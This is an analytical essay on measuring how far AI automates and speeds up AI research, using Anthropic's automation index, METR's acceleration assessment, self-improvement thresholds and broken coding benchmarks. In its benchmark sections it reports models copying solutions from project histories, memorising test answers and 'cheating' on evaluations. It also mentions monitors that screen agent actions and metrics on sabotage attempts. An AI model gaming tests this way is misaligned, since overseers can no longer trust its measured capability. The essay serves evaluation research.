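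Claude also does large chunks of the work at AL3, and people still supervise the work at AL4, so this doesn't mean that Claude does 26% of the research and people do 74%. But people can't read every action they supervise. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, and Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August alone. An automated monitor checks actions before the agents carry them out, and a second system reviews them afterwards and refers about 50 cases a week to people. These checks are meant to catch dangerous behaviour, so they don't measure how often a researcher corrected an agent's science.

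The absence of AL5 depends partly on how level 5 is defined. Epoch's definition allows "little or no" human involvement. Anthropic's, as described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, requires a system to identify a problem, decide what work it calls for, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without people. A task that a researcher describes in one sentence and never looks at again might reach level 5 under Epoch's definition but not Anthropic's. A kind of task rated AL4 overall may include some tasks that Claude finished alone. Still, the absence of AL5 fits an outside assessment by METR, which concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

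The rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to be sampling error. Even if each of the 378 most specific kinds of task counted as one observation, the standard error on 26% would be only about 2 points. But the share above a threshold can jump even when the underlying change is small. Suppose the raters give AL4 to any kind of task on which people make at most three decisions. In February, 26 out of 100 kinds of task need four decisions, and the other 74 need eight. By August, every kind needs one fewer. The AL4 share rises from 0% to 26%, although the average number of human decisions falls only from about 7 to about 6. Conversely, if the 74 kinds had dropped from eight decisions to four and the other 26 had not changed, people would have been making far fewer decisions, but the AL4 share would have stayed at zero. Publishing the share at every level each month would make both cases easier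 to spot.

Claude's ratings may also be wrong, as Anthropic acknowledges in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

### How much each task counts

Measuring the share of AI research done by AI requires choosing a unit of research. The unit could be tasks, the hours people spend on them, or the hours people would need to do them without AI. Different units can give very different shares from the same facts.

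Say a research team does 100 one-hour tasks a week, 40 of which are data preparation. AI then takes the lead on data preparation, and a person spends 4 hours a week supervising it. Because data preparation now takes people so little time, the team does 400 of these tasks a week. People still do the other 60 tasks.

| What the team counts | Share of the work AI leads |
|---|---|
| Hours people spent before the change | 40 of 100, or 40% |
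| Hours people spend now | 4 of 64, or 6% |
| Tasks done now | 400 of 460, or 87% |

Weighting tasks by the hours people now spend on them understates AI's share, because a task counts for less the more completely AI takes it over. If AI needed no supervision, data preparation would drop out of the index and the AI-led share would be zero. Counting tasks instead can overstate AI's share, because agents can inflate the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces or repeating it.

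Using the hours people spent before the change avoids both problems, but it requires a record of those hours. For work that people never did without AI, an evaluator could estimate how long a skilled person would take, as METR does for its time horizons.

Engadget reports that Anthropic believes any frontier model developer could reproduce Anthropic's method using their own data and have a third party validate the result. That would be valuable, but two companies that had automated the same work could still publish shares of 6% and 87% if they weighted that work differently. Business Today notes that Anthropic lists the lack of a standard methodology among the difficulties. A company that publishes such a share should also publish the weights used to calculate it.

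### When the mix of work changes

Even with agreed weights, the index can rise when AI has not become more autonomous at any kind of work. Suppose research consists of running experiments and setting direction, and AI leads 40% of the first and 5% of the second throughout the year. If running experiments grows from 30% of all the work in March to 50% in September, the index rises from 15.5% to 22.5%.

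| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment-running, share of all work | 30% | 50% |
| Direction-setting, share of all work | 70% | 50% |
| AI leads, of experiment-running | 40% | 40% |
| AI leads, of direction-setting | 5% | 5% |
| Index with the current mix | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Index with March's mix | 15.5% | 15.5% |

In March the index is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5% = 15.5%. In September it is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%. The company could truthfully announce that AI now leads a larger share of its research, but not that its AI has become more autonomous, because AI needs as much help as before on both kinds of work.

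The last row keeps March's mix, the same correction as for the easier tasks in the intervention example, and the entire 7-point rise disappears. Statisticians measure inflation the same way, by pricing a fixed basket of goods every month.

This kind of shift is likely because a laboratory has good reason to run more experiments when AI makes them cheaper. The work that AI leads therefore tends to grow fastest, and an index that uses the current mix and counts the volume of work will then overstate the growth in autonomy. That index is still the right one for measuring how much of today's research AI leads, for example to decide how many supervisors to hire.

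Usually the mix and the autonomy will both change. Suppose AI leads 50% of experiment-running in September instead of 40%. Using each month's own mix, the index rises by 12 points, from 15.5% to 27.5%. Using March's mix for both months, it rises by 3 points, from 15.5% to 18.5%. Using September's mix for both, it rises by 5 points, from 22.5% to 27.5%. Neither mix is more correct, since the same improvement raises the index more when it applies to a larger share of the work. A careful evaluator would report both results and say that between 3 and 5 of the 12 points come from greater autonomy.

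Anthropic's task list dates from July 2026, but its chart of automation levels goes back to August 2025. If the company rated the earlier months on July's tasks with July's weights, changes in the mix of tasks didn't cause the rise from under 1% to 26%. The choice of July would still matter, because a list drawn up after AI has reshaped the work gives most weight to the tasks that AI made common. If the company used each month's own mix, an unknown part of the rise could come from changes in the mix.

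The basket's categories also have to be narrow enough. "Running experiments" might cover both repeating an old experiment and setting up a new one. If AI leads most of the repeats and almost none of the new ones, a shift towards repeats raises AI's share within the category, and a basket that fixes only the mix of broad categories won't remove this effect. This is a good reason to prefer a basket with 378 kinds of task to one with six.

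A fixed basket of tasks omits any kind of work that appears after the basket is drawn up. Chan and colleagues give the example of researchers spending much more time reviewing AI logs. Suppose this reviewing grows to a quarter of all the work and people do all of it. AI still leads 15.5% of the old tasks, but only 0.75 × 15.5% = 11.6% of all the work. If AI instead did all of the new quarter, for example because agents were preparing results for other agents, it would lead 11.6% + 25% = 36.6%. The fixed basket would give 15.5% in both cases.

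Old tasks can also become unnecessary. Epoch points out that AI systems may not need to write memos summarising their findings if they can communicate with each other in some other way. A low rating on memo-writing would then make the index too low. Epoch also accepts that future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, in which case a list based on human workflows would "completely miss the action".

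Price statisticians handle new products by periodically updating the shopping list and measuring one period with both versions. A company could likewise rate one month's research using both its old and new task lists. If the old list gives 20% and the new one gives 16%, readers know that the 4-point drop comes from the change of list. They still have to decide whether the new work belongs in a claim about autonomy. Checking AI output does belong, because people only have to do it when AI is used, and leaving it out would credit the AI for work that has gone back to people. Reporting an old-list index and a separate figure for the new work would at least separate the AI's share of the old work from the question of whether the new work counts.

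### The share of code that AI writes

The share companies publish most often is the proportion of their code that AI writes. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's figure that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. Anthropic's figure, mentioned earlier, is over 80% of merged code. Headlines about the essay in which Anthropic gave this figure differ on the number. The Next Web's is *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and The Decoder's is *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

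These figures don't establish that Anthropic has automated more of its research than Google, because they cover different kinds of code. Google's figure covers new code across a company that makes many things besides AI models, while Anthropic's covers code that has been merged, meaning accepted into the company's shared codebase. Much code also has mixed authorship, as when a person rewrites half of an AI draft, and each company has to decide whom to credit.

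AI's share of the code can rise even if people write as much code as before. If people write 100 lines a day, the AI share is 50% when AI adds 100 lines, 80% when it adds 400, and 90% when it adds 900. The share would also rise if a new model wrote 200 lines to do the same thing the old one did in 100.

People also have to review the code AI writes. The Next Web reports that this review has become the constraint at Anthropic, which the company describes as a case of Amdahl's law, where speeding up one part of a process leaves the next slowest part as the limit. If a change takes five hours to write and five to review, having AI write 100% of the code instantly would make the work at most twice as fast, because a person would still spend five hours reviewing each change.

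Writing code is also only part of building a frontier model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into two broad kinds, one of which is engineering, and engineering includes both writing code and tasks such as setting up infrastructure. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude was writing over 80% of the merged code by May but led only 26% of the research and development in August. The code share also has little room left to rise, so it would barely change if people went from directing Claude closely to supervising it lightly.

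### What else a company could count

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, ten of which relate to how far AI has automated research. Most of these ten use records or surveys that don't require anyone to rate individual tasks.

| Metric | What a rise would suggest | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | AI could do more of the work | Real research is messier, and test answers may leak into training data |
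| Results of AI working alone, compared with people and mixed teams | People add less | The gap depends on how skilled the people are and which tasks they get |
| Computing efficiency (less computing for the same score) | Research is producing improvements faster | The improvements may come from people's ideas or larger training runs |
| Speed-up that staff report | AI helps more | Novelty inflates estimates, and staff may forget tasks they no longer do |
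| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | AI has a say in direction | Staff may understate AI's part, and the decisions may be poor |
| Researchers' time spent on directing and checking AI | AI does more of the underlying work | Priorities may have changed, or worse output may need more checking |
| Number of researchers (here a fall matters) | The work needs fewer people | Funding and hiring conditions also change |
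| Computing used to run models internally | Agents do more research | More efficient models need less computing for the same work |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Machines are replacing labour | Training runs may be larger, or chips dearer |
| Actions AI may take without approval | The company delegates more | Staff may grant exceptions or approve without looking |

The share of spending that goes on computing, which Chan and colleagues call the capital share, is among the easiest to calculate, because companies already keep the accounts:

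capital share = computing costs for research / total research spending × 100

Suppose a company spends $600 million on computing for research and $400 million on researchers' pay, so its capital share is 60%. The share rises to 75% if the company doubles its computing to train a larger model, or to 69% if chips instead become 50% more expensive, but AI does no more of the research in either case. The share can also fall while automation increases. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each researcher more productive. If competition for researchers doubled their pay, the capital share would drop from 60% to 43%.

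They suggest reading the capital share alongside how the company divides its computing, which helps separate spending on agents from spending on training. Anthropic has published one such breakdown, in which safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development in a week in July, and about 12% of its computing for AI-driven research. These figures describe what the research is for. To track automation, one would want to know what fraction of all research computing is AI-driven and whether that fraction is growing.

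Tracking how researchers spend their time is more relevant to claims about autonomy, because it measures human involvement directly. Chan and colleagues imagine software that monitors researchers' screens and sorts their time into research activities, such as writing code or designing experiments, and activities that involve dealing with AI, such as prompting it and reviewing its output. They would count a shift from the first group to the second as strong evidence of automation. The software would miss time a researcher spends thinking about a problem on a walk, and it couldn't measure how hard someone concentrates while reviewing.

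A larger difficulty is that time spent dealing with AI should rise and then fall. Imagine a researcher who spends 50% of the week writing code and 10% dealing with AI. When AI begins to write most of the code under close direction, coding falls to 15% and dealing with AI rises to 40%. When AI can take a high-level request and needs little checking, coding might fall to 5% and dealing with AI to 10%. Time spent dealing with AI is then the same as at the start, although the researcher is far less involved in the coding. Someone tracking only that figure would think the automation had been reversed, so the company needs to report time spent on the underlying work as well.

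The remaining four metrics concern oversight: how often a company's checks catch an AI told to sabotage research, how models behave in tests for misaligned behaviour, how many defects AI-generated work contains, and how often AI has tried to subvert real research. The defect rate matters most for measuring autonomy because Epoch's scale includes no standard of quality. If the AL4 share rises while defects per task stay level under equally thorough review, that is much stronger evidence of greater autonomy than a rise in the share alone.

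Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics lag behind events, and that a single task that still needs people can hold up research otherwise done by AI. If setting direction is 2% of the work and AI leads everything else, an index of AI-led work is 98%. Handing direction-setting to AI would raise the index by only 2 points, but people would no longer choose what to build next. A company can show when this happens by publishing a list of the tasks that people still lead alongside its index.

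## Inferring self-improvement from the pace of progress

If AI speeds up AI research, a company's models should get better faster than they used to. An evaluator can check for this from the results alone, by measuring whether successive models are improving more quickly. Anthropic's automation index can't show whether research has sped up, because Claude could lead a quarter of the company's research without speeding it up if researchers spent the time they saved on checking Claude's output.

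To infer greater autonomy from a faster pace of progress, the evaluator would also have to show that AI caused the faster pace and that it did so with less human involvement than before.

### Acceleration as a ratio of slopes

A capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's index is called the ECI, and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. If one plots each model's score against its date, the slope of the line through the points is the pace of progress, in index points per year. Acceleration is the ratio of two such slopes:

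acceleration = slope in the recent period / slope in the reference period

If a company's index rose by 10 points a year in the reference period and by 19 in the past year, the acceleration is 1.9. An acceleration of 1 means the pace hasn't changed, however fast it is.

The choice of reference period can change the answer a lot. Say the index rose by 8 points in the first year, 12 in the second and 19 in the third. The third year's pace is 1.9 times the average of the first two years, but only 1.6 times the second year's. Later progress looks like an acceleration when it is compared with an unusually slow start.

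A one-off jump can also be mistaken for a faster rate of progress. One company might gain 19 points in a year by improving steadily, while another gains 10 points at its old pace and 9 from a single breakthrough. If nothing else changes, the first company will gain 19 points next year and the second will gain 10. Telling the two cases apart requires results from several models released after the jump.

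Mixing release dates with training dates can also create a false acceleration, because companies finish training models months before they release them. Suppose the gap is three months, and an evaluator dates the older models by release but the newest by the end of its training. A year of ordinary progress then seems to have taken nine months, so progress appears to be moving at 1.33 times its true rate.

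An index that tracks the best model from any company can speed up even when no single company does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, describes the same effect in revenue. The combined revenue of the frontier companies he charts grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic made up more of the total. A capability index could behave the same way when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one. Measuring one company against its own past avoids this problem.

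### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR made that comparison for Anthropic. It examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the published argument relies largely on the index.

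Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval excludes 1, so random scatter in the scores is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than this estimate. It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project came to share this view, though they disagreed among themselves. According to the newsletter thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

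The estimate has also risen as newer models were added to the data. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and at 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR says its figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic hasn't released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, there are three of these models, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

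As thezvi points out, the public models alone are consistent with a one-off jump, in which Claude Mythos was a single large step and the pace of progress otherwise stayed the same. He considers that explanation untenable once the unreleased models are included. Including them is the right way to distinguish a one-off jump from a faster pace, but three models over a few months are not many, and nobody outside the company can retest them.

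METR gives several reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration:

- It may have given too little weight to causes of Anthropic's progress other than AI.
- The AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify.
- Anthropic's rate of progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low.

The second of these matters most for a claim about research. Developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a program can check them. Models may therefore improve faster on such tasks than at choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. METR could not get a single useful evaluation design from the models it tested, which suggests that this gap exists.

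It also gives three reasons why the estimate may be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in the models' real-world effects. The third reason is that automating more research tasks could speed progress up again, but a faster pace next year is compatible with 1.9 being right for the past year.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

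METR attributes most of the present acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Infobae reports METR's estimate of that share as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If progress is actually only 1.3 times as fast, the same share gives 1.24 times.

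That percentage can't be calculated from the index, because the index would rise in the same way whatever made the models better. METR therefore had to weigh the possible causes, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. Anthropic's training runs could still have been getting larger, but steady growth in compute was already part of the old pace, so it can't explain an acceleration. Interviews and surveys were also consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress.

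Other causes remain possible, such as more researchers, more computing for experiments, or a good idea that someone had without AI's help. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when its recent period begins. The 1.9 is therefore an average over months in which AI's contribution was probably growing, while the 80% applies only to the end of that period.

Progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI self-improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of progress, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The apparent cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People can invent a better kind of model without AI doing any research. Anthropic also credited people with the jump in capability that came with Claude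 Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company's statement that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the people involved to confirm this.

An experiment would give better evidence than ruling out alternative explanations. Anthropic could take 40 comparable research projects, choose 20 at random to go ahead without AI, and compare how long the two groups take to reach a stated result. The projects without AI would still benefit from software that AI had already improved, so the experiment would underestimate AI's total contribution. A company that believes AI doubles its pace would also expect to lose a lot of time on the 20 projects without it. Without such an experiment, even insiders are uncertain. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish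 agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

### Faster research without more autonomy

Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, it might not have become more autonomous. People at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them and less through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw some signs that such contributions will soon play a larger role.

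To see how far assistance can go, let p be the share of the work that AI speeds up, measured by the time it used to take, and let s be how many times faster that part becomes. If the parts follow one another, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes half of the work 10 times faster, the whole takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the old time, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster, the speedup is 1 / (0.45 + 0.046), or about 2. In either case, a researcher may still have started, steered and checked every project.

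Very different arrangements can produce almost the same pace.

| How AI contributes | Overall speed-up | Work AI does with no human time |
|---|---|---|
| Every task takes 53% of the time it used to, with a person involved throughout | 1.9 | None |
| Half of the work goes 10 times faster, with a person involved throughout | 1.8 | None |
| 55% of the work goes 12 times faster, with a person involved throughout | 2.0 | None |
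| AI takes over 47% of the work and people do the rest as before | 1.9 | 47% |

An index of capability can't distinguish the last row from the others, and moving from one row to another barely changes it. Suppose AI does half of the work, and supervising it takes people a tenth of the time they used to spend on that half. If they then stop supervising it, that half becomes fully autonomous, but the overall speed-up only rises from 1.8 to 2, because people still do the other half at their old pace. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes both figures.

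Autonomy can rise without progress accelerating. A company might hand half of its projects to agents and halve its research staff. Its models would improve at the same rate as before and the ratio would stay at 1, even though people were doing far less of the work.

Acceleration is evidence about human involvement if the number of researchers and their hours stay the same. A doubled pace then means that people put in half as many hours for each point on the index. But a faster computer cluster could have the same effect without the AI becoming more autonomous. The inference gets stronger as the speedup grows. A speedup of about 2 times leaves people plenty of room to direct the work closely. If research went 50 times as fast with the same staff, people could spend at most 2% of their former time on each unit of progress, which would leave little room for close direction.

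### Asking staff and timing developers

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the gain they had estimated a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

If these answers were right for all of the staff's work, and progress moved in proportion, Anthropic's index would be growing at about 12 times its old rate, but it is growing at about twice its old rate. The two numbers would be consistent if the staff were thinking only of the roughly 55% of their work where AI helps most, but the polls don't establish that. METR treats the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company.

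Limited computing power is one reason for that gap between a person and a company. A researcher who can set up experiments four times as fast still has to wait for chips to run them on. If the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of how fast the staff work, making them four times as fast doubles the pace, and making them twelve times as fast multiplies it by about 3.5.

People can also mean different things by "12 times as productive". An engineer might use AI to build a chart viewer in one hour that would have taken her 12 hours by hand. She would never have spent 12 hours on it, because it was worth only about two hours of her usual work. AI made her 12 times as fast at this task but only roughly doubled the value of her hour.

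Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, prompted by an earlier claim of a fourfold gain at Anthropic, defines such a gain more exactly. The company would have to be indifferent between its present situation and one in which it had no AI assistance but every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, writing and thinking. Redwood Research considers a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely. The post, on the forum LessWrong, gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. These figures are also one person's impressions, and they predate the models that the October polls asked about, so they don't refute the later answers. They show how much smaller the estimate can be when the question covers all of a person's work.

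In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already written that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk from automated research. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

The best-known study in that research is a randomised trial from early 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI tools on each task. Random assignment matters because developers would otherwise choose AI for the tasks that suit it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it was making them faster (METR, *June August 2025 progress report*, 2025).

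This trial's measurement of how AI affects programmers is now out of date. METR presented it as a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting, and by February 2026 was reporting new data on how AI accelerates software developers. The trial is still relevant because skilled people misjudged even the direction of AI's effect on work they knew well. That is a reason to discount a self-reported twelvefold gain, but not to assume that the true gain is zero.

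Repeating the trial gets harder as the tools improve. Developers who rely on AI may refuse to work without it or withhold tasks where it would help most. The remaining tasks are then the ones where AI helps least, so the trial underestimates its effect.

METR has since used surveys too. Its *Featured Research* describes an early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR says there are reasons to doubt the size of this gain. The figures are far below those from Anthropic's polls, but those polls came later, were about a stronger model and surveyed staff at the company that builds it. Asking about the value of the work also avoids some of the problems with tasks like the chart viewer.

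Estimates based on company records don't rely on anyone's impressions, but they do require assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual researcher there gets done. A simple version of the argument treats research output as the square root of code times other work. If other work stays the same, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output. If half of the new code is padding, the real increase in code is fourfold and the output only doubles. Both figures are for an individual researcher, and the company's gain could be smaller if computing is limited.

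The same collection includes a study of 5,305 transcripts of METR's own technical staff using Claude Code, which tries to put an upper limit on the productivity gain. An evaluator can use a transcript to estimate how long a person would have needed to do what the agent did. As with the chart viewer, some of those tasks weren't worth doing by hand, so the estimated time saved overstates the benefit.

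### What would show a self-sustaining loop

A company can work twice as fast because of AI and stay at that pace indefinitely. But recursive self-improvement in the strong sense requires each gain in capability to speed up later research enough to make up for further gains being harder to find.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* expresses this condition as a reproduction number, like the one that epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

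R = χa / σ

Here, *a* is how much a small gain in capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit which survives the development pipeline, and σ is how quickly research gets harder as capability advances. An extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle when R is above 1, and its effect fades when R is below 1.

For example, with a = 0.5, χ = 0.6 and σ = 0.4, R is 0.75 and the loop can't sustain itself. Suppose the company then clears a testing backlog, raising χ to 0.9, so that 90% of the potential benefit gets through. R rises to 1.13, although the model is no more capable or autonomous than before and people may be doing the testing. Conversely, a highly autonomous research agent contributes little to the loop if most of its results fail evaluation.

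The pace of progress is a poor guide to R. In the model, buying more chips or hiring more researchers speeds up progress without changing R, so a company can advance quickly with no self-sustaining loop. And a loop that has just crossed the threshold may be invisible. Near R = 1, the effect of a small extra improvement grows at a rate of about

vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

where v is the current pace of progress and τ is the delay before an improvement makes later research more productive. Take R = 1.2, a delay of six months, and a pace at which research gets harder by vσ = 0.5 per year. The growth rate is 0.1 / 1.3, or about 8% a year, so the effect takes nine years to double. One year of index scores would not reveal it. However much the company speeds up the rest of its research, the rate can't exceed ln(R)/τ, which here means doubling every 1.9 years. To go faster than that, it would have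 to shorten the delay or raise R.

Looking at one company, as METR's assessment did with Anthropic, may also miss a loop that runs through several. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 alone, and improvements at each one add 0.4 to the other through published research and shared tools. Together they have an R of 1.1, which is enough to sustain a loop that neither could sustain alone.

Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related threshold using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Suppose a 1% gain in capability makes research 0.6% more productive but makes the next gain 0.8% harder to find. The feedback is then too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself, but it would be strong enough if the 0.6% figure rose to 0.9%. METR's *Notes* describes the paper's topic as whether feedback from AI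 research could produce self-sustaining acceleration.

To tell which side of the threshold a company is on, an evaluator would need to estimate these quantities over several development cycles. One approach is to randomly assign research teams either the newest model or its predecessor, and measure how much more the teams with the newest model achieve. The evaluator would also need to know how much extra work it takes to gain the next index point when the AI help stays the same. Repeating both measurements for each model generation would show whether the benefit of a better model was keeping up with the growing difficulty of the research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* notes that existing evaluations measure parts of the loop but don't yet identify how much an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later development.

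METR looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or computing for training or experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. In the model, a bottleneck would reduce χ or increase σ, so finding none makes further acceleration more plausible. The newsletter thezvi goes much further and writes that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement possibly less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that the benefits of AI will keep outpacing the difficulty of the research, which nobody has measured.

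Ramez Naam bases his sceptical reading on the length of task that agents reliably finish alone. In the OpenAI figures he used, that length was about the same in July as over the first seven months of the year taken together. If agents had been getting rapidly better at doing research alone, the July figure should have been clearly higher. This is good evidence against inferring autonomy from acceleration, but much weaker evidence against the acceleration itself, since researchers assisted by agents can speed up while the agents' unaided success stays flat. OpenAI's figures also stop in July, before Anthropic had finished training two of the three unreleased models behind METR's estimate.

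## Checking that the measure has not changed along with the system

METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic compares the company's recent progress with its progress since early 2024. That comparison only works if a point on the index means the same at the start and end of the period. More data can't correct for a change in the measure or the test conditions, so evaluators need to check separately whether answers have leaked, the test software has been replaced, the system has learned to recognise the test, or graders have become more generous.

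### Faulty and leaked tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. A model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and passes if its change satisfies tests it can't see. Developers widely used the set to track autonomous software engineering until February 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems. The most common fault was a test that enforces details the issue doesn't mention. In one case, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails.

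The faulty problems make up about 16% of the full set. If no agent could pass them honestly, and all the other problems were sound, a perfect agent would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for real progress to show.

A model that has seen the answers can score above that ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the issue didn't explicitly mention, and in its reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the issue for some of them. A leaked answer affects a measure of autonomy in the same way as unrecorded human help, because on real work the agent would have had to ask someone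 for the missing detail.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it as well. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the set), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the set was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

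The 80.3% score is a warning sign. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solved every sound task would score 72.6%, so at least 7.7 points came from broken tasks. By the same count, tasks whose tests let incomplete fixes pass make up only 4.1% of the set, so they can account for at most 4.1 of those points. The rest came from tasks with misleading or incomplete prompts or overly strict tests. Models may have guessed well from the surrounding code, or they may have found the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, relays a finding by the coding company Cursor that closing off those records and restricting internet access cut one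 model's score from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Broken tasks can make an improvement look smaller than it is, while leaked answers can make it look larger. Suppose an agent's success rate on sound tasks rises from 50% to 60%, but 30% of the tasks in the set are impossible. Its score rises from 35% to 42%, a gain of 7 points instead of 10. If the newer version has also memorised answers to a fifth of the impossible tasks, it scores 48%, and the gain looks like 13 points. Newer models are more likely to have memorised answers because their training data include more of what people have written about the test.

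Evaluators should audit the tasks, including those the agent passed, before relying on a change in the score. The Verified audit looked only at problems a model often failed, which helps find tests that are too strict but can easily miss lenient ones. OpenAI also recommends privately written tasks, which an evaluator can compare with public ones. If an agent gains 13 points on public tasks and 7 on new private tasks of similar difficulty, a leak is the most likely explanation. The evaluator should also decide beforehand how to score copied answers, since METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed only in how METR scored cheating.

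### One model, two harnesses

Even when the tasks are sound, scores can differ greatly when the software around the model changes. ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, scores a model by how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline results for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so a fair comparison has to match those settings as well.

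| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness adds 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Nobody helped the model under either harness, so both scores measure unaided work. The Standard harness shows how models compare under one minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

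Comparing scores from different harnesses can overstate how much a model has improved. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored under the Standard harness. That comparison shows a gain of 92 points, but the gain is 55 points when both models use the Standard harness. The other 37 come from changing the harness and the reasoning effort.

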